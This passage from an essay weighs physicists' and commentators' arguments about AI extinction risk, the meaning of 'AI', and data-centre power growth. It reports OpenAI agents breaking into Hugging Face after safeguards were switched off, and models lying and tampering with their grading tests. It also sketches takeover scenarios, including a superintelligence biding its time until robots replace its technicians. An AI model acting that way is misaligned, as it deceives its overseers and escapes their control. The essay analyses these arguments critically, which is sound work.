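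It is unclear whether Collier has ever addressed human extinction directly. None of the accounts of the 2023 video mentions extinction, alignment or a loss of control. In those accounts, "ruin everything" means worse jobs, unfair refusals and ugly pictures. The data scientist discusses six separate points, including whether bad art is immoral, and would probably have discussed a claim about the end of humanity if he had noticed one. Still, what other people left out of their notes is weak evidence about an hour-long video, and weaker evidence about her other videos. The accounts don't support citing Collier as saying that AI cannot wipe us out.

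### The mistake about mortgages

About 28 minutes in, Collier claims that banks must have a human check each mortgage application, and shows an excerpt from a press release by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending. The data scientist, who works in that industry, calls the claim "completely untrue". As he reads the release, the bureau is suspicious of models that are hard to explain and insists that lenders who use them still give reasons for rejections, but it does not ask for a human to look at the application.

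This is his reading of the release, but it fits the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons for a refusal, and its implementing regulation expressly provides for statistical credit scoring. Neither requires a person to review the decision.

Lenders commonly use logistic regression, which multiplies facts about an applicant, such as income and missed payments, by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. People in the industry call this a "glass box" because they can see how each fact changed the total. Lenders have been moving to gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A short list of weights can't explain such a model's result for an applicant. In mid-2023 lenders were trying out several ways to explain these results, but the data scientist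 could not tell which methods regulators would accept. He also doubts that human underwriters are the safeguard Collier takes them for. People are black boxes too, he writes, and can give inaccurate reasons, discriminate unlawfully or commit fraud.

He is also unconvinced by her story about the fraudster's namesake. He finds that failure incredibly unlikely, and he points out that an ordinary refusal is a bet on probabilities, so often most of the people a lender declines would have repaid. Suppose a lender loses five times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. It breaks even when the chance of default, *p*, satisfies 5*p* = 1 − *p*, so it should refuse anybody whose *p* is above one in six. Among applicants with a 20 per cent chance of default, it then turns away four who would have repaid for each one who wouldn't. A careful human underwriter with the same figures would refuse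 the same people, so the software has not malfunctioned.

The error matters because Collier presented human review as the existing rule when lenders were already leaving many individual decisions to models. She can still argue that nobody should use AI to make decisions, because that is a view about what ought to happen, whatever lenders do now. A borrower has a real grievance when a bank refuses a loan because of a model it cannot explain, and the regulators whose release she misread were worried about that problem.

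Outside lending, the data scientist makes mistakes of his own. He defends songs in the style of Prince by fairly pointing out that musicians have always imitated one another, but he wrongly adds that Marvin Gaye's heirs successfully sued Ed Sheeran. Gaye's family won against Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams. Sheeran was sued by the heirs of a man who had co-written a song with Gaye, and he won in May 2023. Ironically, the data scientist discovered Collier through her video on Gell-Mann amnesia, the habit of spotting a source's errors on a subject one knows and then trusting it on everything else.

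### Whether firms will hire people back

The data scientist thinks Collier is probably right about jobs but too sure of it. His rule is that machine learning needs large amounts of unambiguous truth to learn from before it can overtake experts. A program can check whether a chess position is checkmate, and a bank eventually finds out whether a borrower paid. Nobody can check in the same way whether writing is good, so he did not expect ChatGPT to surpass human experts. He found it "practically useless" for his own coding and writing because it got him perhaps 75 per cent of the way, and finishing the job took all the time he had saved.

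He also saw a threat to jobs that Collier seems to have missed. Where 75 per cent is good enough, a firm's customers can skip the firm and ask ChatGPT themselves. The work then disappears without any employer deciding to replace anyone.

His rule has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. Engineers now train language models on programming and math problems whose answers a program can check. By his reasoning, the models should surpass people in programming and mathematics well before they do in essay writing.

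Collier's forecast has the same weakness, since it holds only as long as the machine stays bad at the job. She expects firms to rehire people because the replacement disappointed them. If the replacement is good, firms have no reason to hire anybody back, on any terms, and workers could end up worse off than she predicted.

### Emily Bender's version

Some scholarship supports the slogan "AI does not exist". The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon coined it in 1955, when they applied for money to run a two-month summer project at Dartmouth the following year. They wanted to work on programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and "self-improvement" by machines, among other things. They needed a name that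 would cover all these topics, appeal to funders and distinguish their project from Norbert Wiener's related work on cybernetics. Bender concludes that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use.

The four also conjectured that people can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. She argues that by calling this a conjecture, they excused themselves from supporting it or defining its terms, and then went on as if it were true. Fiction also helped them by giving their audience a picture of thinking machines before scientists spoke about them in earnest. Karel Čapek had written a play about robots in 1920, and Isaac Asimov had published his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942.

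Today, Bender writes, people apply the term "AI" to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match faces and produce text, and even to systems that can supposedly tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. Using one name for all of these suggests a single thing that can learn anything, but they are separate systems, each built for its own purpose.

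Defining AI by comparison with people is also difficult. Pocket calculators would once have qualified as AI if the term covers anything that does what only people could do before, while no machine yet qualifies if it must do everything people do. Bender also doubts the concept of human "intelligence", which she regards as ill-defined and rooted in race science and the belief that one number can capture a person's mental abilities.

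Like Collier, Vassilis Galanos, a digital sociologist at the University of Stirling, claims in *Does AI Even Exist?* (2025) that AI does not exist. Galanos thinks intelligence is better seen as relational and compares technology hype to informal credit. The data scientist, who builds such systems for a living, is blunter. He admits that his profession uses the word "AI" loosely for marketing, applying it to whatever they build next but not to what they did before.

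Bender's history is convincing, but her claim that the systems are all purpose-built fits some of them much better than others. A protein-folding program does little but fold proteins. A large language model can translate, write programs, summarise reports and answer questions about chess, and its makers did not build a separate part for each. One could answer, as the data scientist does about ChatGPT, that such a model has only one task, producing text like a person's. But that one training task can require many abilities, because translations, computer programs and plans of attack are all text.

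Bender distinguishes three meanings of "general". A system may work on data that its developers held back from training. An algorithm may be useful for many kinds of training data, although each system trained with it is specialized. Or researchers may want to build a system that learns as flexibly as a person, the ambition she finds most troubling. Today's language models are general in the first sense. They are also less specialized than the systems in the second sense but less flexible than those in the third, and much of the argument about danger concerns systems in that range.

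### What follows if the label is empty

"AI does not exist" can mean two things. The data scientist who agrees with Collier means that nothing in 2023 had a person's general ability. Bender makes the broader claim that the term doesn't refer to any definite thing.

The narrower claim has little bearing on whether a catastrophe is possible, because it leaves open what people will build next. The data scientist called AGI hypothetical and didn't expect it soon, but he acknowledged this limit by adding that he did not know the future.

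The broader claim, that AI does not exist, does even less to refute the warnings. Botanists have no category of weeds, since a weed is just a plant that a gardener doesn't want, but giant hogweed still burns the skin. One can test whether a warning depends on a label by removing the label and seeing what is left. For example, a program might find unknown flaws in other software, write code to exploit them, and copy itself onto the computers it has entered. That description doesn't mention intelligence, and engineers can test whether a given program fits it. The four steps of the argument for catastrophe don't depend on the word either.

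An empty label does weaken other arguments. If protein-folding software and chatbots share little more than a name, then success with proteins is no evidence that chatbots will soon do biology. A forecast of what "AI" will do by some date is hard to assess unless the forecaster says which systems it covers. The 2023 statement about "the risk of extinction from AI" has this problem, because its signatories never specified what they meant by "AI".

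Collier also groups different systems together. Her beaker example comes from an image classifier, her refused customer from a bank's screening software and her Pocahontas essay from a chatbot. She counts all three as failings of AI, even though her title claims that AI does not exist. If Bender is right that these systems are unrelated, an image classifier's mistake is not evidence of whether a language model can plan.

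### Her later videos

By the beginning of 2025 Collier had released *Billionaires want you to know they could have done physics*. The only account of it at any length is *Billionaires Could be a Rare Breed of Physicist* (maken8, 2025), which mixes her points with advice to buy Bitcoin and is reliable for the gist at most. Collier argues that billionaires exploit people and still want the public to find them clever and relatable. She also criticizes John Galt, the genius in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Nothing in the account concerns AI. Viewers she persuaded might well be slower to trust rich founders on technical matters, whether those founders promise superintelligence or warn against it.

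In the summer of 2025, a new habit among chatbot users became known as "vibe physics". The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *Various and Sundry* (2025), describes it as people persuading themselves that they can solve fundamental scientific problems by chatting with a language model. The best-known case was Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber, who said on a podcast that he would follow a thread with ChatGPT or Grok until he reached "the edge of what's known in quantum physics". Landymore covered the story critically in *The Former CEO of Uber Kind of Sounds Like He's Losing It*.

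Kalanick, a billionaire, thinks a chatbot has brought him to the frontier of physics. This combines two of Collier's subjects, but no video by her about it has been reliably documented with a title and date. His confidence doesn't show what models have since done in physics when competent people checked the results.

She made her clearest later statement on chatbots in an early 2026 video, *this is what 2 years of chatgpt does to your brain*. She was responding to Marcel Bucher's Nature column, "When two years of academic work vanished with a single click". In what appear to be her words, quoted in *For your consideration*, the column perfectly captures how "consistent daily use of chat boxes destroys your brain". One academic's misfortune can't establish that. Researchers would need to compare heavy users with similar people who don't use chatbots, preferably testing both groups before and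 after.

In April 2026 she turned to an older technology in *physicists don't know how planes work*. Her reading list includes two books on the physicist Lord Kelvin, an interview with him about aeronautics, and a list of people who denied that flight was possible. Two chapters are titled "are we calling that flying?" and "aviation was not his field". The titles recall the dispute over the word AI, but her description of the video doesn't mention AI, and it isn't clear from the chapter titles alone whether she intended the parallel.

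Her view appears not to have changed by 2026, though the evidence is thin. In 2023 she warned about people who trust a tool beyond its limits, and in 2026 about what the tool does to people who rely on it every day. The victims now include users as well as workers and borrowers, but in her account the machine still does nothing on its own. No reliable text records whether she thinks the systems have become more capable since 2023, or whether she has an opinion on the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

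## How other physicists and science communicators divide

Hossenfelder and Collier both trained as theoretical physicists but came to different views of AI, and other physicists are also divided. Tobias Osborne, a theoretical physicist in Hannover, uses thermodynamics to argue that runaway AI is a fantasy. David Deutsch of Oxford, a founder of the theory of quantum computers, argues from the laws of physics that a machine with a mind like ours must be possible. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees that such a machine is possible and argues for a ban on superintelligence.

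### Osborne on thermodynamics and liability

Osborne is a professor at Leibniz Universität Hannover and a co-founder of Innovailia, a science communication firm. Business Insider's *Focusing on future AI doom lets companies dodge responsibility today, professor says* quotes the thesis of his January 2026 essay: "The apocalypse isn't coming." He added that the dystopia is already here.

The part of his case based on physics concerns the intelligence explosion, which he calls "a religious eschatology dressed up in scientific language" (eschatology is doctrine about the end of the world). He thinks such scenarios fail once energy use and thermodynamics are considered. Computers turn electricity into heat, so they need a power supply and a way to remove the heat. He wrote that these "aren't engineering problems waiting for clever solutions" but consequences of physics.

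He is right that growth has to stop somewhere. A data centre that doubled its power use every six months would need about a million times as much power after ten years, which no grid could supply. But the argument for catastrophe requires only a system that plans better than people do, not runaway growth. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking is physically possible with very little energy.

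Osborne's political argument is more original. He told Business Insider that companies which present themselves as guardians against the end of civilisation get treated "like national-security actors rather than product vendors". They get secrecy, public subsidies and deferential regulators, and other people suffer for their mistakes, whereas an ordinary vendor is liable for the damage a faulty product causes. The harms he lists are low-paid work labelling training data, the copying of artists' and writers' work without consent, the high energy use of data centres, a flood of generated text, and psychological harm to chatbot users. He thinks the apocalyptic stories persist because they are easy to market and difficult to falsify.

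Osborne wants governments to apply existing product liability and duty-of-care laws. He doesn't oppose the technology, and he praises language models for helping people whose disabilities make writing difficult.

The political half of Osborne's argument depends on the physical half more than it may seem to. If an intelligence explosion is impossible, legislators waste any time they spend on it. If it is possible, it makes sense to treat the companies partly as a security matter, and Osborne would have to show that they have escaped liability as a result. His remedy of liability makes sense either way, because a company that had to pay for all the damage its agents caused would guard them more carefully. People who fear a takeover therefore have their own reason to support it. But liability could not be enforced after human extinction, the worst case.

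Andrew Rogoyski, who started out as a physicist at Britain's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory and later helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey, makes a more exact version of the physical objection. In September 2026 he argued, in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, networks and technicians, all of them scarce and many fragile. In most scenarios, he wrote, cutting the power or disconnecting the network would stop the machine. He added that a real superintelligence might see this and conclude that destroying the industry that keeps it running would be foolish. It might also realise that it knows the physical world only through text and video, and so be careful. He worries more about incomplete intelligences that pursue narrow objectives.

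Rogoyski's point about AI's dependence on people addresses the third and fourth steps of the argument for catastrophe, which Osborne's argument from thermodynamics does not. But it gives a hostile superintelligence a good reason only to wait. Rogoyski himself says that the dependence holds "at least for the foreseeable future". A patient superintelligence would keep the technicians happy until it had robots to replace them. Pulling the plug would also work only if somebody noticed the danger in time.

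### Ball on the stories people tell about machines

Philip Ball, a science writer with a degree in chemistry and a doctorate in physics, is more concerned with language than with power stations. His first long response to the warnings of September 2026, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), appeared within days of Coxon's resignation. In it, Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, but he criticises the journalists who interviewed them. When CNN asked Coxon to describe how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Ball thinks CNN should then have asked whether that was all he had. He also complains that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at 10 per cent, a figure Ball says Hubinger plucked out of thin air.

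Ball treats optimists the same way. He reports that drug developers stare into the distance when Demis Hassabis forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

His best point is about responsibility. News reports said that the OpenAI model had "gone rogue", and the independent report that OpenAI commissioned described agents with "workstreams", "coordinators" and "recruiters". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich, whom he quotes, noticed that nobody described the corporation in similar terms, as a principal investigator bound by professional norms. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the engineers' role, which this language omits. They had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and inadvertently left the model a route to the internet, and they could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention.

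Mitchell's facts make the incident weaker evidence about the products on sale than the headlines suggested, because the model's safeguards were off. They are much less reassuring about the future, because the argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on companies being competent. If engineers at one of the leading laboratories can forget to close a security gap and then fail to monitor it, Rogoyski's off switch offers less protection than it seems to. It is also consistent to blame OpenAI for the gap and to worry that the agents did something nobody had asked for.

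In October Ball went further in Prospect and argued that the AI industry sets the terms of the whole debate. He thinks it can do this because we already know the story from fiction. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and Samuel Butler included a chapter about machines in *Erewhon* in 1872. In Čapek's 1920 robot play, artificial workers from an assembly line rebel and wipe out humanity. Technology companies have added a myth about super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and whose genius makes those inventions so dangerous. If technical progress is also a law of nature, nobody has a choice about it. Ball writes that the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves, so he doesn't accuse them of simple fraud.

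Ball connects this with an old habit of treating the mind as a machine. When critics call a chatbot glorified autocomplete, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others reply that people who are speaking are just predicting the next word too. Ball says linguists would disagree. He also cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who thinks such comparisons teach us to see ourselves as faulty machines, to be replaced with better ones. Ball sees the real successes as systems that do one thing very well, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold2.

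Ball writes that "the real counter-argument" concerns the framing, not the probabilities. This is a mistake, because the history of a story can explain why people believe it quickly, but they would believe it just as quickly if it were true. Nuclear war resembles the Book of Revelation, yet the missiles exist. The framing doesn't settle whether a system that plans better than people could escape their control. Ball objects that the numbers people put on this risk have no basis, but that leaves the probability unknown and doesn't show that it is small.

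His charge that the industry profits from the story is also more tentative than his headline. He writes in the September article that alarm "might even become a kind of salesmanship", because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. This explanation is plausible for a chief executive but hard to apply to someone who resigns. By the end of November he was describing the movement behind AI as a whole in religious terms, much as Osborne had. In *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, Ball (2026) finds a "fever dream of techno-utopianism" and a rapture "cribbed from science fiction" instead of wisdom.

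### Deutsch on minds that explain

Unlike Ball, David Deutsch thinks the mind is a kind of program. In 1985 he argued that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes. A brain is a finite physical system, so some program must do whatever a brain does. In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he concluded that the laws of physics imply that AGI is possible.

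Deutsch thinks the missing piece is an understanding of how people create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that Darwin guessed at evolution and Einstein at relativity, rather than extracting them from measurements or examples, and that each then looked for errors in his guess. Deutsch calls a being with this ability a universal explainer, because it could in principle explain anything that can be explained. He holds that programs that find patterns in text lack the ability and that more computing power won't supply it. Somebody must first work out in philosophy what the ability is.

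Unlike most sceptics, he argues that a program able to create explanations would be a person, with the same moral standing as any other. Locking it up or forcing it to obey would be slavery, and slaves have good reason to rebel. In his view, people should bring it up much as they would a child, by teaching and argument. He also argues that it would have no powers permanently beyond human reach, because two universal explainers can differ only in speed and memory, and people can use machines to add to their own.

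Followers of Deutsch often add that moral knowledge grows along with other knowledge, so a mind that surpassed us in physics would also understand better than we do why murder is wrong.

Much of this can be true without making anyone safer. Human beings are universal explainers, and they have enslaved and exterminated one another for most of recorded history, sometimes under the direction of very well-educated men. The point about speed and memory also underestimates how long it would take us to upgrade ourselves. If a laboratory ran a million copies of such a person, each thinking ten times as fast as we do, together they would get through ten million years of thought in one year, long before the rest of us had better memories. And a system may not need to be a person to be dangerous, since a chess program can beat us without explaining anything.

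Popper also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. This counts against forecasters who give a date for superintelligence, but also against anybody who says that the missing idea is a long way off. The argument applies more to the content of discoveries than to their pace. For decades, chip makers planned on doubling the number of transistors about every two years without knowing which inventions would make it possible.

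Deutsch and the people he criticises both think that a mind at least as good as ours would be very hard to control by force, though both sides tend to understate this agreement. Deutsch concludes that we shouldn't try to control such a mind, while his opponents think we shouldn't build one until we know how to control it.

### Kaku and Carroll on chatbots

Two other well-known physicists gave their views on chatbots in 2023. Michio Kaku, a string theorist at the City College of New York and television presenter, told CNN in August that chatbots were glorified tape recorders that splice together snippets people have put on the web and pass the result off as their own. Sean Carroll, a physicist and philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, devoted a solo episode of his podcast *Mindscape*, "AI Thinks Different", to language models that November. He argued that they don't model the world and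 have no goals or feelings, and that words like "intelligence" and "values" mislead us because we learned to use them about people. When he gave a chatbot familiar puzzles with some detail changed, it tended to give the answer to the original.

Carroll's argument is better because he tested it and it explains why a fluent system can still fail. Kaku's comparison to a tape recorder doesn't account for chatbots' ability to answer new questions, which Hossenfelder had pointed out that March. But both men were describing only that year's models. Carroll's claim about goals matters most for existential risk. If he means that a language model doesn't want anything, he may well be right, but the argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on whether it does.

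### Hawking, Rees and Tegmark

Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that such a machine could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that people couldn't compete because biological evolution is slow. The following year he explained that he feared competence, not malice. A superintelligence would be very good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared it to a person who builds a dam and drowns the ants in the valley without hating them.

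Hawking's anthill analogy corrects the common misunderstanding that the argument needs an evil machine, but it doesn't show that the machine's goals would differ from ours. Ball remarks in Prospect that people treated Hawking's prophecies with the gravity due to a guru, and Hawking had indeed never worked on AI. He also died in March 2018, before modern chatbots appeared, so he was reasoning from general principles, as Osborne does. The two disagree about how far self-improvement can go.

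In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Martin Rees, the former Astronomer Royal, gave our civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. In 2012 he helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. His odds cover every kind of disaster, including engineered diseases, so they are not an estimate of the danger from AI alone.

Tegmark is the physicist most active in the campaign. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a pause in March 2023. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0* he defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. He argues that this ability depends on how matter processes information, not on whether it is carbon or silicon. Nothing in physics suggests that the human brain is the best possible arrangement. The definition is useful because it avoids the dispute over whether machines "really" think.

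Tegmark has debated the policy analyst Dean Ball. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, they discussed whether a moratorium would be better than regulation or liability, how likely each of them thought doom was, and what might go wrong if only one country banned superintelligence. The last question is the hardest for Tegmark, because a country that stops by itself loses its lead and gains no safety if a rival carries on.

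Opponents of superintelligence sometimes argue from consent as much as from danger. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), a speaker argued that most people want tools they can control, such as tools that cure cancer or prevent traffic accidents, while the companies want to build something closer to a new and smarter species. The speaker compared this to letting aliens with superior technology invade, and said that "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco" should not make such a decision. This is a strong point about democracy, and it would stand even if the chance of disaster were small. The alien comparison is an incomplete picture of the danger, because aliens would bring their own ships and purposes, while an AI system starts out on our electricity with aims that its makers have at least tried to choose. The more one doubts that the makers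 succeed in setting those aims, the better the comparison fits.

### Hank Green and where he got his facts

Hank Green, the best-known science presenter on the worried side, is not a physicist. He co-founded the educational channels SciShow and Crash Course, and he warned of catastrophe in a video called *We've Lost Control of AI*. According to a partial transcript in an unfinished essay on the website fromjason.xyz, Green said that computer code can mimic the agency of a person "without us really knowing how", and that this keeps some people up at night. He then cited the 2023 extinction statement and the Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives who had signed it.

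The essay's writer noticed that Green read the statement almost word for word but left out "extinction". By this account, viewers heard that AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics, but not that the signatories feared extinction. The writer admits that Green may have wanted to spare people the anxiety, but suggests that he was embarrassed. Outsiders can't know his motive. Either way, the omission matters because the signatories had agreed on that word, and a presenter who appeals to their authority should repeat what they signed.

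The writer's larger complaint is that every point in the video goes back to three loosely connected organisations: Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and Control AI, a group that lobbies for limits on advanced AI. The writer says they push claims that have not passed peer review and ask for rules that would suit the large companies. If the writer has traced the sources correctly, this is a real fault in a video presented as a survey of expert opinion, because viewers need to know when a claim comes from an advocacy group, even if the claim is right.

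The complaint is better evidence about the video than about the danger. Hinton and Bengio don't work for the Center for AI Safety, and they had their own reasons for signing its statement. The three organisations also want different things, since Anthropic builds the systems that Control AI wants to restrain.

Green has encouraged other videos with the same outlook. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that grew out of effective altruism, thanks him for a "massive shoutout" to its series *AI in Context*. The makers of the series are open about their interest in the subject, but they still looked for people who disagree. For one episode, described in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, they interviewed Nate Soares, a leading pessimist, for five hours. They also spoke to a congressman, a former AI adviser to President Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who reacted very differently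 to Soares's claims. The presenter, Aric, came away more worried, but he told viewers that humanity might manage, as it has so far with nuclear weapons on high alert.

### Tyson's change of mind

Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York and hosts *StarTalk*, changed his public position more clearly than any other physicist discussed here. In a keynote at the Rev 4 conference, apparently in June 2023, he dismissed the idea of mechanised overlords dominating the world. He granted that AI needed some checks and balances. But in remarks quoted in InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt*, he said that heads of companies were telling people to be afraid, "and we presume they understand what they're talking about". He preferred to talk about navigation apps and the time that computers save.

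By March 2026 he wanted a treaty against building superintelligence. He chaired that year's Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate, "The Rise and Reckoning of AI", at his own museum (American Museum of Natural History, *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, 2026). TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* reports that he told the audience superintelligence was lethal and "nobody should build it". He said everyone would have to agree to this by treaty, though he acknowledged that treaties are not perfect. India Today (2026), which covered the remarks on 23 March, noted that he still saw many benefits in the rest of AI.

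He made both points again in September, when a reporter stopped him in New York to ask about the whistleblowers. He spoke of a "risk of taking us all over" and asked company heads and world leaders to prevent something like mutual assured destruction, according to TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026). He wanted guardrails at the "edge" of the technology, then listed the good it does.

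It is unclear what persuaded him. He had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton on *StarTalk* shortly before the debate, and The Singju Post had a transcript online by early March. In the interview Hinton explained, among other things, how researchers came to model machines on networks of brain cells instead of on logic. Hinton may have persuaded him, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

Tyson has also given time to the other side. His guest on StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker* was a science writer who attacks billionaires' predictions about space empires and uploaded minds. Things I Know Nothing About's *Dear Neil deGrasse Tyson, You're Wrong About the Singularity* criticises the programme and says Becker's leading argument against the singularity was that exponential growth always hits a ceiling and bends into an S-curve. It agrees that each individual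 technology does this, citing vacuum tubes, which reached their limit and were replaced by something better. Both sides are right about the curve, but the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so we can't tell from the shape alone whether the ceiling is just above human ability or far beyond it.

A person can doubt the singularity and still want superintelligence banned. Tyson may think machines will surpass us without an intelligence explosion, or that they probably won't surpass us but nobody should take the chance. It is harder to reconcile his 2023 position, which treated domination by machines as something from films, with his 2026 position that nations should negotiate about it.

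### Aaronson's reasons for changing his

Scott Aaronson also changed his mind, over a longer period than Tyson, and unlike Tyson he explained why in detail. He is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works on quantum computing, close to Deutsch's subject, and he has done safety research at OpenAI. His *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written before the book of the same name was published in 2025, discusses that book, which is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had been saying for decades that AI might soon overtake people and kill everyone. Around 2008 Aaronson, like most of his colleagues, thought this was possible in theory but that worrying about it was "comically premature".

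He gives three reasons for shifting his position. The first is how capable AI has become. He writes that it was probably the greatest scientific surprise of his lifetime that engineers could get such abilities "merely" by training neural networks on massive computing power. The second is that models have lied to people in pursuit of a goal and tampered with the tests meant to grade them, as Yudkowsky had said such systems would. The third is that AI companies have raced one another and dropped earlier safety promises when they became inconvenient.

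Aaronson's reasons differ in strength. The AI systems' abilities show that he and his colleagues were wrong about timing, their main objection in 2008. The systems' lying and cheating, like Christiano's examples, are relevant to the second step of the argument for catastrophe. None of the three reasons shows that a system would seize or keep power, and Aaronson doesn't claim that they do.

Aaronson still has two large doubts. One is about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's ability and its goals are independent, so a superintelligence could have almost any goal, including a murderous one. If understanding instead brings decency with it, a superintelligence would be kind. Aaronson illustrates the thesis with a human example: a doctorate doesn't make anyone less likely to become a Nazi. He was about to debate the thesis with Soares and was sceptical of its strong forms, though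 he thought the answer far from obvious. Deutsch's followers feel more certain about this question than about any other.

He also has a practical doubt about the book's scenario, in which the AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories and releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the earth in hours or days. He says a large part of him "screams out" that there must be bottlenecks nobody has fully accounted for. Hossenfelder made much the same objection to Aschenbrenner's predictions about robots.

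Even so, Aaronson thinks that a reader who accepts only a quarter of the book should want governments to be more cautious. This is reasonable because a few per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify a rule that imposes little burden, even for a reader who doesn't believe the part about nanotechnology.

One reader of Aaronson's blog objected that society should concentrate on the problems AI causes today. Aaronson replied that in 2015 sensible people had wanted to discuss bias in Facebook's recommendations, and had dismissed as ridiculous the idea that machines would write college essays and solve Olympiad problems. Another reader answered that those people had been right, because ten years of early worrying had achieved little on alignment, and researchers can study alignment properly only once they have an AI to study.

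Aaronson largely conceded this. In 2008 he had asked Yudkowsky's circle what exactly they wanted him to do about the danger, and he still thinks it was a good question. He also grants that Yudkowsky may have made things worse by drawing rich men's attention to AGI and so helping to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. But he says the requests are now ordinary ones, such as safety and transparency rules and more alignment research. He wishes he had come round earlier, without needing events to "bonk me over the head".

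## Do energy and data rule out an intelligence explosion?

Hossenfelder argues that energy and data are too scarce for an intelligence explosion, at least for now. Osborne claims that thermodynamics makes runaway AI impossible. We can compare her claim with what companies have built since 2024, and his with what physicists know about how much energy computing requires.

### How fast the power is arriving

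In Nautilus, Hossenfelder doubted Aschenbrenner's dates of 2028 for a 10-gigawatt cluster and 2030 for a 100-gigawatt one. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year. In September 2026 the largest AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

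If the largest site keeps doubling its power every year, the number of doublings gives the wait in years:

log₂(10,000 ÷ 946) ≈ 3.4

log₂(100,000 ÷ 946) ≈ 6.7

That means 10 gigawatts in early 2030 and 100 gigawatts in mid-2033, so Aschenbrenner's dates look two to three years too early. By November, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had reached about 1,037 megawatts, overtaking Colossus 2. Starting from that figure changes the dates by only a few weeks.

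These dates are rough. The data from Pilz and colleagues fit growth of anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2 times a year, which puts 10 gigawatts between late 2029 and late 2031 and 100 gigawatts between 2032 and 2036. The two datasets also differ because Epoch AI counts only the power for the computing hardware, while Pilz and colleagues include cooling and other losses. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, an Amazon site needs about 1.2 times as much power as its hardware, so New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts in total, and 10 gigawatts would arrive in late 2029.

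So far, power has grown faster than Pilz and colleagues expected. Their extrapolation gave 600 megawatts for June 2026 and would have reached about 800 by November. But construction plans suggest that growth will slow. The largest project on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Doubling every year would give about 2,900 by then. Epoch AI lists a project only once construction has started, so a larger one may still appear. Even so, a 10-gigawatt site in 2028 would have to be more than four times the size of anything companies are now building, so Hossenfelder's doubts about the date look justified.

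Aschenbrenner could still be right, because a cluster doesn't have to be in one place. Pilz and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have reportedly already trained models across several sites. The five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list add up to about 9.1 gigawatts by 2028, though they serve competing companies. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's Stargate programme alone has plans for about seven gigawatts and a target of ten. A single company could therefore have 10 gigawatts years before any single site does.

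The world uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and a one-gigawatt site that doubled every year would need all of it in 2038. Companies would run into problems well before then. Pilz and colleagues note that a 9-gigawatt site would need the output of nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial facility uses, and that its owners would have to get permits, scarce equipment and the neighbours' consent. Pilz and colleagues think the supply of chips and money could keep up until 2030, but expect power to become the main constraint.

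### Whether better AI needed that power

No one has built a 10-gigawatt cluster, but AI systems have improved a great deal since Hossenfelder's essay. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. The time horizon therefore doubled at least four times in thirteen months. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks of that length. Most of the tasks also involve software and have answers that a program can score, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace somebody for two working days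 in any job.

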